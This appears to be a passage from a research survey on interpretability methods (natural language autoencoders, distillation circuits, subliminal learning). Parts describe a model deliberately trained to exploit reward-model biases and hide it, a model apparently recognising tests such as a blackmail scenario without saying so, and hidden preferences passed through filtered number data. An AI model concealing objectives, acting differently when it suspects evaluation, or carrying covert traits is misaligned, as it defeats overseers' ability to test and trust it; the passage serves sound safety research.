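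In another test, the model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. If the model got this last question wrong, Bazzani and Mossing removed the mark and asked again to find out whether the mark had caused the mistake. A judge had to work out the cause from the NLA's text.

Two of their measures, described earlier, got worse after the first 100 training iterations while reconstruction kept improving. The table shows them alongside the others.

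| What the text should reveal | Change after the first 100 iterations |
|---|---|
| A secret word that the model has learned to conceal | Improved for most of training |
| A concept that the researchers added to the activations | Improved for most of training |
| Whether a misleading mark caused a wrong answer | Little change |
| The age group of a blog's author | Little change |
| The period in which a book was written | Declined |
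| A plausible method behind an answer to a mathematics problem | Declined |

Bazzani and Mossing also suggest reasons for the other patterns. The activations may contain little information about an author's age, so the texts soon include all of it. For the secret words, the verbalizer may still have been learning to report what it could already read from the activations.

They also tried to reduce confabulation directly, using a language model's judgements to reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they penalised false claims throughout training, the texts became vague. For an announcement by Cornell's Korean language programme, the ordinary NLA had invented events at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA trained with the penalty described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, "likely university setting". If a specific claim earns one point when true and loses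 one when false, a verbalizer that is right a quarter of the time loses half a point per claim on average. It can avoid this loss by making no specific claims.

Adding the reward only at the end, for 50 more iterations, worked better. Claims about the input became substantially more accurate, and the texts became only slightly vaguer. The NLA got worse at reporting concepts added to the activations, but Bazzani and Mossing saw no other meaningful decline. However, the reward didn't cover claims about the model's inner state, because the judge had instructions to ignore claims it couldn't check. After such training, accuracy on checkable claims is therefore weaker evidence about uncheckable claims than it would be without the training.

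### Evidence that the text comes from the activation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran their Claude NLAs on five tests where they knew what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training on all five, though some gains were small. The Opus 4.6 NLA, for example, went from 83 to 86 per cent on a set of classification questions. A language model that read the original input would probably do well on all five tests, so they can't show that the NLA reports anything beyond the input.

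*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) ran a stricter test on three copies each of four open models. Each copy had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The word was "moon" for one copy, "ship" for another and "snow" for the third. All three received the same prompt, which contained none of these words. At the prompt's token positions, the NLA named the copy's own word 12 to 25 per cent of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8 per cent.

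The difference in what the verbalizer wrote about the three copies must have come from their activations. If it had only recovered and paraphrased the prompt, it would have written the same things about all three. It also could not have learned the words in its own training, because Torrielli and colleagues used the NLAs released for the original models without changing them.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the same NLAs vectors that no input had produced. They made these vectors from analogies, by adding and subtracting the activations for single words. For example, adding "Greece" and "Oslo" and subtracting "Athens" should give a vector that points towards "Norway", if directions in activation space carry meaning in the expected way. The texts named the target word 80 to 87 per cent of the time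 and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Even in cases where the activation for the second added word ("Oslo" in the example) never evoked the target by itself, the combined vector did so 77 to 82 per cent of the time.

These results are good evidence that the verbalizer reads concepts from activations. But they concern single words, and a sentence about what a model is doing with a concept is a much stronger claim.

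### Editing the text to change behaviour

If the text describes something the model uses, changing the description and converting it back into an activation should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's text suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was preparing to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and ran both versions of the text through the reconstructor R. The difference

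Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

gives a direction in activation space. They added it to the model's activation h at the line break, scaled by a strength α relative to the length of h:

h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖.

With α at 0.5 or above, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. Many lines were partly garbled, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at about 50 per cent. Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect in Opus 4.6. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

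The direction Δ depends only on the reconstructor and the two texts, so it might push the model towards "mouse" even if the verbalizer had been wrong about the plan for "rabbit". The experiment therefore shows that words in these texts correspond to directions that affect the output. The claim that there was such a plan also relies on the earlier research, which found by a different method that Haiku 3.5 was planning this rhyme.

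A second edit does not put the desired answer into the text. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt (the developer's instructions) contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's texts mentioned it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the texts for one token of the system prompt and added the resulting direction to the activation there. The model then gave odd numbers more often than with a random direction of the same kind. It still always answered with a number.

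They conclude that the text captured the model's belief about the situation before it chose a number. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which the added direction works like a new instruction stating that the formula penalises even numbers. On this reading, the result shows that the state influences the choice, but the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards one kind of output. A random direction is also a weak control, because most random changes to an activation do little. The behaviour also depended on the size of the reward, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

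### Finding a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the NLA in a complete investigation of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Those researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

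An automated investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, questioned the target and used various tools. It succeeded if its report established that the target knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. With an NLA, it sometimes succeeded without access to the target's training data. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but did not reliably help the investigator find their common cause. AI Beat (2026), a secondary source, reports success rates of 12 to 15 per cent with NLAs and under 3 per cent with other interpretability methods.

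The NLA's training data contained none of the synthetic documents, but both of its halves began as copies of the misaligned model. The verbalizer might therefore have named the Oxford study from its own weights instead of the activation. The information is genuine either way, which may be enough for an investigator. But if it came from the weights, the text may not be a true account of what the target was computing at that moment.

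Some evidence suggests that the activations did contribute. NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the reward-model concept, and previous research had found features for that concept only in the earlier layer. The secret-word experiments provide clearer evidence, because those verbalizers had no source for the word other than the activations.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

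The application most relevant to safety testing is detecting evaluation awareness, meaning that a model represents its situation as a test. A model that suspects a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, without mentioning its suspicion. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and didn't mention a test, but the NLA's texts contained phrases such as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

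To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript of the model's responses and had a language model grade the NLA's text for each token. They counted the model as aware in a transcript if at least one of the 50 texts referred to a test or benchmark. Since nobody can observe what the model believes, they made three kinds of change that should strengthen or weaken its belief that it was being tested.

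*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* first compares evaluations with real use. The measure exceeded 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The rate was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1 per cent in real conversations.

They also steered the model using a direction computed from the difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched prompt without this statement. Adding the direction raised the measure on all six evaluations in the main experiment, and subtracting it lowered the measure. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11,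 although some differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

The percentages themselves mean little. If each text had an independent probability q of mentioning a test, the chance that at least one of 50 did so would be

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰.

When q is 0.6 per cent, this is already 26 per cent. On the blackmail evaluation, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant part of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

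Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they argue that none of the three experiments shows that this state is a belief. It could represent the artificial tone of a prompt or the format of a benchmark, and the measure would still change in the same direction.

This objection is strong against the comparison with real use and the rewritten prompts, because both changed the tone and format of the input. It is weaker against the steering, which left the input unchanged and used a direction derived from an explicit statement about testing. But that direction could represent the topic of testing rather than a belief that a test is under way. There is a hint of this problem in the real-use transcripts. Two of 50 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, were counted as aware of being tested, and both were conversations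 about designing evaluations.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld base their objection to the evaluation results on a general argument. They imagine a text that describes a state as occurring with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words identifies the state, which may be all the reconstructor needs. The part about softening bad news explains what the state does. Deleting that explanation, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction, whether or not the new claim was true.

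They interpret the deletion test the same way. False claims related to the document helped reconstruction more than unrelated false claims did, as one would expect if the reconstructor responds to closeness in meaning. On this view, true claims help most because they are usually the closest in meaning. The test also covered only claims about the input, so it provides no evidence that the reconstructor can identify a true explanation of the model's processing.

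Fraser-Taliente and colleagues would accept much of this. They treat the texts as a source of hypotheses and support each case study with another method. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice fails where it matters most. Researchers can plant a hidden objective in a test model and check whether an NLA finds it, but they have no known objective to check against in a production model that may be deceiving them. Šekrst and Geld also criticise Anthropic for telling general readers that activations encode "Claude's thoughts" and that the new method "does speak for itself—literally", which could lead a regulator to treat an NLA's text as testimony.

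Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to measure the difference between identifying an activation and describing it correctly. The experiment used a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and scored each description by the cosine similarity between the reconstructor's output and the actual activation. For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï compared the NLA's description for that conversation with its descriptions for eight others. The matching description scored higher in all 320 comparisons.

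Another language model then changed one claim in each text to something that did not occur in the conversation, keeping at least 96 per cent of the wording. The original text scored higher than its altered version only 60.2 per cent of the time. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this is hard to distinguish from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Rewording a text without changing its meaning had little effect on the score, so a private code doesn't seem to explain the result.

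Šekrst and Geld's argument predicts this contrast, but the test has a serious weakness because Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's original text is true. Lek and colleagues found that 93 per cent of the assertions in the text from Anthropic's NLA for this model were contradicted or unsupported. If the rate was similar in these conversations, most of the comparisons were between two false claims, and even a perfect judge of truth would score close to 50 per cent. A better test would start from claims that someone had already checked against the conversation.

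The philosophical argument, which doesn't depend on this experiment, establishes that a reconstruction score can't support an explanation of what a state does. The NLA trained on false descriptions shows that the score hardly supports claims about the input either. The argument doesn't establish that the explanations are usually wrong. The secret words and the analogies show that NLA texts often name concepts that are in the activation, and the edited texts show that some of those concepts affect behaviour. In most of these cases, it is still unknown whether the model holds the concept as a belief, a plan or merely a topic.

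An account of what a state does should help predict how the model would behave if something were different. Bazzani and Mossing cite an experiment on predicting whether changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several activation-based methods, including NLAs, gave no improvement over reading the transcript alone. Their own test with the misleading mark is similar, and its scores rose early in training before levelling off, so the texts may contain a little of this information. Activations may not hold much more, since a model can respond to a hint without representing anywhere what it would have answered otherwise.

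## Distilled students: same outputs, different internals, and hidden signals in the data

A natural language autoencoder produces text for people to read, but distillation aims only for a network that takes less compute to run, so a student's unreadable internals are not in themselves a failure. Problems arise when people assume that a student that gives the same answers as its teacher also works the same way, or that harmless-looking training text can teach only what it appears to contain.

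### Softened outputs and the distillation loss

A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and a language model does the same for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / (exp(z₁/τ) + exp(z₂/τ) + …).

The number τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 these are the network's ordinary probabilities, and a higher temperature makes them more even, or "softer". Suppose a teacher and a student are both given a photograph of a cat. The teacher's logits for cat, dog and car are 5, 3 and 0, and the student's are 5, 1 and 1.

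| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, τ = 1 | 0.876 | 0.119 | 0.006 |
| Student, τ = 1 | 0.965 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Teacher, τ = 4 | 0.528 | 0.320 | 0.151 |
| Student, τ = 4 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |

Both networks predict "cat", but the teacher's probabilities also show that this cat looks more like a dog than a car, which the student has yet to learn. The distillation loss is the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the student's, averaged over the training examples. For this example, the divergence is 0.134 at τ = 1 and 0.036 at τ = 4. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) multiplies the loss by τ², which raises the value at τ = 4 to 0.57.

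Softening gives unlikely answers more influence on training. Raising τ from 1 to 4 increases the slope of the loss with respect to the student's car logit from 0.01 to 0.24, while the slope for the dog logit grows in size only from 0.10 to 0.43.

Since only outputs enter the loss, training puts no direct pressure on mechanistic faithfulness, which transcoders can also lack.

### How closely students match their teachers

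Even the outputs of a distilled student often differ from its teacher's. Stanton and colleagues distinguish fidelity, how often a student agrees with its teacher, from generalisation, how well it does on new data. With a small network that reads handwritten digits, student and teacher gave the same answer on over 99 per cent of test images. With ResNet-56, a larger network that sorted colour photographs into 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80 per cent, even though student and teacher had the same architecture and the student had extra synthetic images to learn from.

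With a teacher made of five such networks, the best of several training recipes reached 86 per cent agreement between student and teacher. Students of a different, independently trained teacher often agreed with this teacher nearly as well. Much of the agreement therefore came from student and teacher both being right about the same images.

A student with the teacher's architecture could match it exactly by having the same weights, so a lack of capacity can't explain the gap. Stanton and colleagues found that training fails to reach this solution. A smaller student agreed with its teacher on only 79 per cent of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83 per cent after 5,000. Agreement rose to nearly 100 per cent when they started the student from a mixture of 37.5 per cent of the teacher's final weights and 62.5 per cent random ones. Starting from the weights the teacher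 had before its own training made no difference to agreement on test images, which was 77 per cent either way.

Imperfect copying doesn't always reduce accuracy, since a student can beat a teacher of its own size only by disagreeing with it. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that fidelity was always below 100 per cent, and *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between a student language model's performance and its agreement with the teacher. A distilled model's good test results are therefore poor evidence that it closely copies its teacher's behaviour, let alone that it uses the same method.

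### Circuits in GPT-2 and its student

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared how a teacher and its student work internally. Their main pair was GPT-2, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and DistilGPT2, with 6 layers and 82 million. The main task was to continue a sequence of numbers scattered through distracting text ("Van done in 1. Hat done in 2" and so on). They measured performance as the logit of the correct next number minus the logit of the last number in the prompt.

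A circuit is the set of components, here attention heads and MLP layers, that a model needs for a task. To find it, Haskins and Adams replaced each component's activation with its average over scrambled prompts, and counted the component as part of the circuit if the logit difference fell by at least 20 per cent. Each model kept about 80 per cent of its logit difference when only the circuit was intact, and gave the wrong number a slightly higher logit when only the circuit was disabled.

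They then worked out what each component did, mainly from attention patterns and how similar the activations were in the two models. They checked these roles by copying activations from a normal prompt into a run on a scrambled one and seeing whether this restored the right answer. The table shows how much the logit difference changed when they disabled individual heads.

| Role of the head | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 |
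|---|---|---|
| Finds earlier members of the sequence | −28% | no such head |
| Detects numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Moves number information to the final token | −42% | −73% |
| Attends to the last number, to produce its successor | −35% | −78% |

The student kept most of the attention heads' roles but dropped one, and it relied much more on each remaining head. In GPT-2, MLP layers 9 and 10 both help compute the next number, and a single MLP layer in the student resembles both (cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.69). GPT-2's MLP layer 8 pushes the model towards wrongly repeating the last number, and no layer in the student closely matches it.

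Haskins and Adams disabled components in three teacher-student pairs, and the student's performance fell more than the teacher's in every pair. The student's average drop was about four times the teacher's for the GPT-2 pair, and two to three times the teacher's for BERT and its student DistilBERT and for a pair of Llama models. They attribute this to the students' smaller size, which leaves less room for backup components. A small network trained without a teacher might be just as fragile. They also suggest that students will cope less well with unusual inputs, but disabling components doesn't test this directly.

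Comparing circuits by hand takes a long time, so Haskins and Adams proposed an alignment score. It pairs each teacher component with the most similar one in the student and averages

S × (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

over the pairs. S is the similarity of the two components' activations. I_T and I_S are their influences on the task, each relative to the most influential component in its own model. A pair with a similarity of 0.9 and influences of 0.8 and 0.5 contributes 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

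On the number task, the GPT-2 pair scored 0.95 and the BERT pair 0.89, although the BERT models were closer in performance. Haskins and Adams conclude that models with similar performance can compute differently. The BERT pair is imperfect evidence for this, because neither model did the task well, and two models can fail alike for different reasons. The score also has a narrow useful range, since even GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which were never teacher and student, scored 0.77. The Llama pair scored highest, at 0.98, but its student began as the teacher with some layers removed, so the similarity may come from that starting point rather than from distillation.

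### Adding the teacher's circuit to the loss

One way to constrain the student's internals is to include some of the teacher's internals in the loss. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) did this in *Circuit Distillation*, using a Llama 3 teacher with 8 billion parameters, students with 1 and 3 billion, and two tasks whose circuits researchers had already studied. In entity tracking, the model reads which objects are in which boxes and has to name the contents of one box. In the theory-of-mind task, it has to say what a character in a story believes, for example where Sarah thinks her book is after someone has moved it without her knowing.

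Because the teacher and student differ in size, the method has to work out which of their heads correspond. It disables each relevant head in turn and pairs a student head with the teacher head whose removal leaves performance at a similar level, measured against the student's baseline. This pairing is only a rough guide, because two heads can matter equally for different reasons, and Wadhwa and colleagues call it heuristic.

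The method then compares paired heads with a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). For a batch of inputs, it makes a table for each head of how similar the head's activations are for every pair of inputs, and measures how well the two tables agree. CKA ranges from 0 to 1. Because it only uses similarities between inputs, it works for heads of different sizes and ignores rotations of the activations, which would make a direct comparison of the numbers meaningless. The full loss is

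task loss + λ × sum over paired heads of (1 − CKA),

where the task loss trains the student on the teacher's answers and λ sets the weight of the internal comparison. The table gives accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter student. Except in the second row, training changed only the student's circuit heads, about 11 to 15 per cent of all its attention heads.

| Training | Entity tracking | Theory of mind |
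|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Answers and matched heads | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Answers and whole layers | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Answers and randomly paired heads | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Teacher | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Matching heads improved the student's accuracy, and matching the wrong heads made it worse than no training at all. But higher accuracy doesn't prove that the student adopted the teacher's method, so Wadhwa and colleagues looked inside the smaller student on entity tracking. Training on answers alone left the internals almost as different as before, raising the CKA of paired heads only from 0.37 to 0.41. With the extra loss term, CKA rose to 0.71, as expected, since the loss rewards it directly.

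Two other tests are more informative because they measure quantities that the training loss does not include. In the teacher, certain heads attend from the final token to the correct object. The corresponding student heads gave that object 37 per cent of their attention before training, 44 per cent after training on answers, and 56 per cent after circuit distillation. Wadhwa and colleagues also measured each head's causal effect on the answer. The rank correlation of these effects between paired student and teacher heads rose from 0.18 to 0.27 with answers alone and to 0.55 with circuit distillation. The student's mechanism became much closer to the teacher's but did not fully match it. The method also requires the teacher's circuit to be known beforehand, and researchers have found such circuits for only a few tasks.

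### Equal outputs, unequal latent knowledge

The GPT-2 and Llama students differ from their teachers in performance as well as internals, so a cleaner comparison requires networks with nearly identical outputs. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) makes such a comparison to study unlearning, the removal of a capability from a trained model.

A language model with 100 million parameters was trained on English and Korean, and a second model of the same design was trained on English only. The English-only model was the teacher for two students. One student started as the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both were trained to match the teacher's output probabilities on English and Korean text until the KL divergence was close to zero. By this measure, both students were then as weak in Korean as the teacher.

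Lee and colleagues then trained each network on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had once been bilingual learned it quickly, while the other student learned about as slowly as the teacher. The result was the same for arithmetic when the teacher had never seen multiplication or division. The formerly bilingual student had evidently kept much of its knowledge of Korean, though its outputs no longer showed it. Relearning speed is an indirect measure of retained knowledge, but Lee and colleagues got the same result at several learning rates.

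A student's freedom to differ internally from its teacher can also be useful. Standard unlearning methods suppress a capability without removing it, and a little further training brings it back. Lee and colleagues distilled models that had undergone such unlearning into randomly initialised students. The students kept the wanted abilities but relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the data. The suppressed knowledge was in the teacher's weights but had little effect on its outputs, so the students picked up little of it.

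Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights with random noise and repairing it by distillation. More noise removed more of the latent knowledge but made the repair take longer. In a more realistic test, removing dangerous biological and cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, this approach slowed relearning but also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by about five points. The researchers suspect the score fell because they used too little training data for the repair.

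### A preference hidden in numbers

In these experiments, the student's internals diverged from the teacher's while the outputs stayed close. But training on text written by a teacher can also make a student more like the teacher than anyone intended, because the text contains information a reader can't see. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning.

In the basic design, researchers tell a teacher model in its system prompt that it loves, for example, owls. They then give it a few numbers, such as 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and ask it to continue the list with up to ten more. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. Finally, the researchers train a student, which starts from the same base model as the teacher, on the remaining replies without the system prompt, and ask it about its favourite animal.

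The student often names the teacher's favourite animal as its own. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. One student named the cat as its favourite 87 per cent of the time. Such students also mention their animal when asked for a short story.

The 87 per cent came from a student trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changed the model only slightly. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and adds a correction to each weight matrix. The rank limits how many independent directions the correction can have, and here it was 1, the lowest possible. When training could change all the weights, the student named the cat only 3 per cent of the time.

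This teacher's signal is a by-product of how the network works. The teacher gets no reward for sending a message, unlike the verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder.

### The digit experiment

The effect is easier to analyse in a much smaller experiment, which Cloud and colleagues designed and Kitkana and Arora (2026) reran with 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The network takes images of handwritten digits and has 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning.

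The teacher learns to classify digits using only its ten digit outputs. Each student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns to match only the teacher's three auxiliary outputs on images of random noise, so its training includes no digit images or labels. The students still classified an average of 55 per cent of real digits correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Accuracy in individual runs ranged from 26 to 76 per cent.

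A network with one adjustable weight shows how this can happen. Suppose the digit output is 3w and the auxiliary output is 2w, and w starts at 1. Training on digits raises the teacher's w to 1.1, which also raises its auxiliary output from 2 to 2.2. A student that starts at w = 1 and learns to match the auxiliary output of 2.2 must also raise w to 1.1, so its digit output becomes 3.3, the same as the teacher's. If another student has different fixed connections, so that its digit output is −3w but its auxiliary output is still 2w, the same training moves its digit output from −3 to −3.3, away from the teacher's.

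### The theorem about a single step

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this argument for a teacher and a student that each take one small step of gradient descent from the same starting weights. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derived the corresponding result for the digit experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*.

Let θ₀ be the starting weights and L the loss that the teacher's training reduces. A network with a low L has the trait, such as the ability to read digits or a preference for owls. Let g be the gradient of L at θ₀, which is the direction in which L rises fastest. One training step of size η in the opposite direction changes the teacher's weights to θ₀ − ηg.

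Now take any input x, which need not have anything to do with the trait. Let J be the table of how quickly each output the student must match changes with each weight. To a first approximation, the teacher's step changed these outputs by −ηJg. The student starts at θ₀ and takes a step of size ε to reduce half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. This changes its weights by −εηJᵀJg, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The resulting change in the trait loss is the product of g and the change in weights:

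change in L ≈ −εη gᵀJᵀJg = −εη ‖Jg‖².

A squared length can't be negative, so to this order of approximation, imitation never raises the trait loss, whatever the input. It lowers the loss unless Jg is zero, which would mean the teacher's training had no first-order effect on the matched outputs.

The proof requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. J appears once in the teacher's change in outputs and once in the student's response, and the two combine into a square only because they are the same table. With different starting weights, the product can have either sign, as in the example with −3w.

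The theorem does not fully cover the experiments with language models. It applies to one small training step, whereas real training takes thousands. It also assumes that the student matches the teacher's outputs directly, but a student that learns from number sequences is trained only on tokens sampled from the teacher. In the basic design, the teacher's preference also comes from a prompt, not from a change in its weights.

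Kitkana and Arora tested whether the explanation holds over many steps. At each step they compared the direction that reduces the imitation loss with the direction that reduces the digit loss. The cosine similarity between the two was positive on 78 per cent of steps, but it averaged only 0.0075, so the directions were almost perpendicular. This small overlap was still enough for the student to learn digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed it from every step where it was positive, accuracy on digits fell to 10 per cent, no better than guessing.

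The distillation loss measures how well a student imitates the teacher, and its curves with and without this change were visually indistinguishable, even though one set of students could read digits and the other couldn't. Stanton and colleagues likewise found that starting from the teacher's initial weights made no difference to output agreement. A shared start seems to affect what a student learns besides its target, and output agreement doesn't measure that.

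### How the numbers carry the preference

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) proposes that, in language models, the student learns a steering vector, a single direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. The teacher's vector is the average difference between its activations with the cat prompt and with a neutral one. Training on the numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction.

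Interventions supported this account. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Removing the shift that training had produced in the student eliminated more than half of the preference. The vectors also helped predict which preferences would transfer. Of 16 animals, four had vectors that never made the model name the animal, and none of these four preferences passed to a student.

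On this account, a vector for cats makes the model talk about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it tends to write, in a way that depends on the particular model. The filter removes every trace of cats but leaves the changes in the numbers. A student from the same base model can reproduce those changes by learning the vector, which also makes it talk about cats. In a different model, the vector for cats has different side effects. When Blank and colleagues steered the model OLMo with its own trait vectors, it became worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen, a model from another developer. They acknowledge that a single vector doesn't account for the whole effect.

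The signal may be as simple as how often each number appears. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted the first numbers in 10,000 sequences from a biased teacher. They then generated new sequences by drawing each number independently at random with the same frequencies, so a person reading any one sequence would see only random numbers. In three small Pythia models, these sequences transferred 40 to 92 per cent as much of the teacher's preference as the originals.

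Number frequencies can't fully explain the transfer. In four OLMo models, the same procedure kept only 5 to 36 per cent of it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also notes that shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the signal in the original experiments, although shuffling doesn't change their frequencies.

A student can pick up a preference even from text it wrote itself. In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student wrote continuations of ordinary documents, then trained on them to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, as in standard distillation. A filter removed text that mentioned the animal, but the teacher still gave animal words slightly higher probabilities in unrelated places. Leaving 43 animal-name tokens out of the loss greatly reduced the transfer but didn't eliminate it.

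### How robust the effect is

Researchers disagreed during 2026 about when subliminal learning happens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it was strongest at a middle LoRA rank and vanished when training changed all the weights. It also depended heavily on context. One student, trained under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 98 per cent of its answers to questions about animals when tested under the same prompt. The figure was 13 per cent with no system prompt and 1 per cent with a prompt that called it Qwen, so a test under a prompt other than the training one could easily miss the preference.

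Feng and colleagues traced the middle peak to the choice of learning rate. When they tuned it separately for each rank, transfer fell as the rank rose. High-rank students that had barely acquired the preference acquired it strongly once a penalty kept their weight changes small, and less restricted students needed far more data. Feng and colleagues suggest that these restrictions favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simpler way to fit the numbers than adjusting many number probabilities separately. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer in Pythia without LoRA, so calling the effect an artifact of LoRA is too strong, although LoRA makes it much easier to produce.

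The need for a shared starting model also turned out to be a matter of degree. Tang and colleagues compared small Pythia models that differed in initial weights, training data order, or both. Across many training settings, they counted the students that were more likely to name the animal than any control student was.

| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
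|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer between unrelated models was usually tiny, but the largest gain in the last row was 61 points. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees the direction of the effect only when the models share a starting point.

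Subliminal learning also occurs with data other than numbers and traits other than favourite animals. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals. The preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points in students of a teacher that preferred dolphins, but there was no clear effect for owls. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found transfer through a task that combined images and numbers.

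Skills can pass this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters answered ordinary instructions, and a student from the same base model trained on the answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose by 17 percentage points, and by 32 in a second version that trained only the attention weights. A student from a different base model didn't improve.

The student may inherit something cruder than a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained 56 students on numbers alone, then examined how they represented unrelated images. In 53 of them, the image representations had moved closer to the teacher's trait, such as owls or the colour crimson. The shift was about as large when the teacher hated owls as when it loved them, although students of owl-hating teachers never named the owl as their favourite animal in sampled answers. Asking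 those students about their favourites would therefore have missed the change.

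## What evidence beyond reconstruction supports an interpretation

What researchers find in SAEs, transcoders and NLAs depends on which test they run, as it did with the students of owl-hating teachers. In most of the cases so far, the reconstruction score looked good and another test revealed the problem.

### The tests compared

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of one of these tests, using a label to predict what happens on unfamiliar inputs. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for latents that could indicate whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". One latent, with a label about mentions of living rooms, ranked an English sentence containing the phrase above one without it 99 per cent of the time. With French translations, this fell to 64 per cent, where guessing would give 50. They then tried the phrase alone in 15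 other languages. The latent was most active on the English version and didn't respond to the French one at all. Its label was accurate for the English sentences but too broad as a description of the latent.

The table compares this test with those from earlier sections.

| Test | What it rules out | What it leaves open | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error measured by part | A high total score that hides a large loss in the low-variance parts | Whether the latents are the right ones | SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed a third of the content |
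| Repeated training | Latents that depend on the random seed | Mistakes that every run makes | In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in another run |
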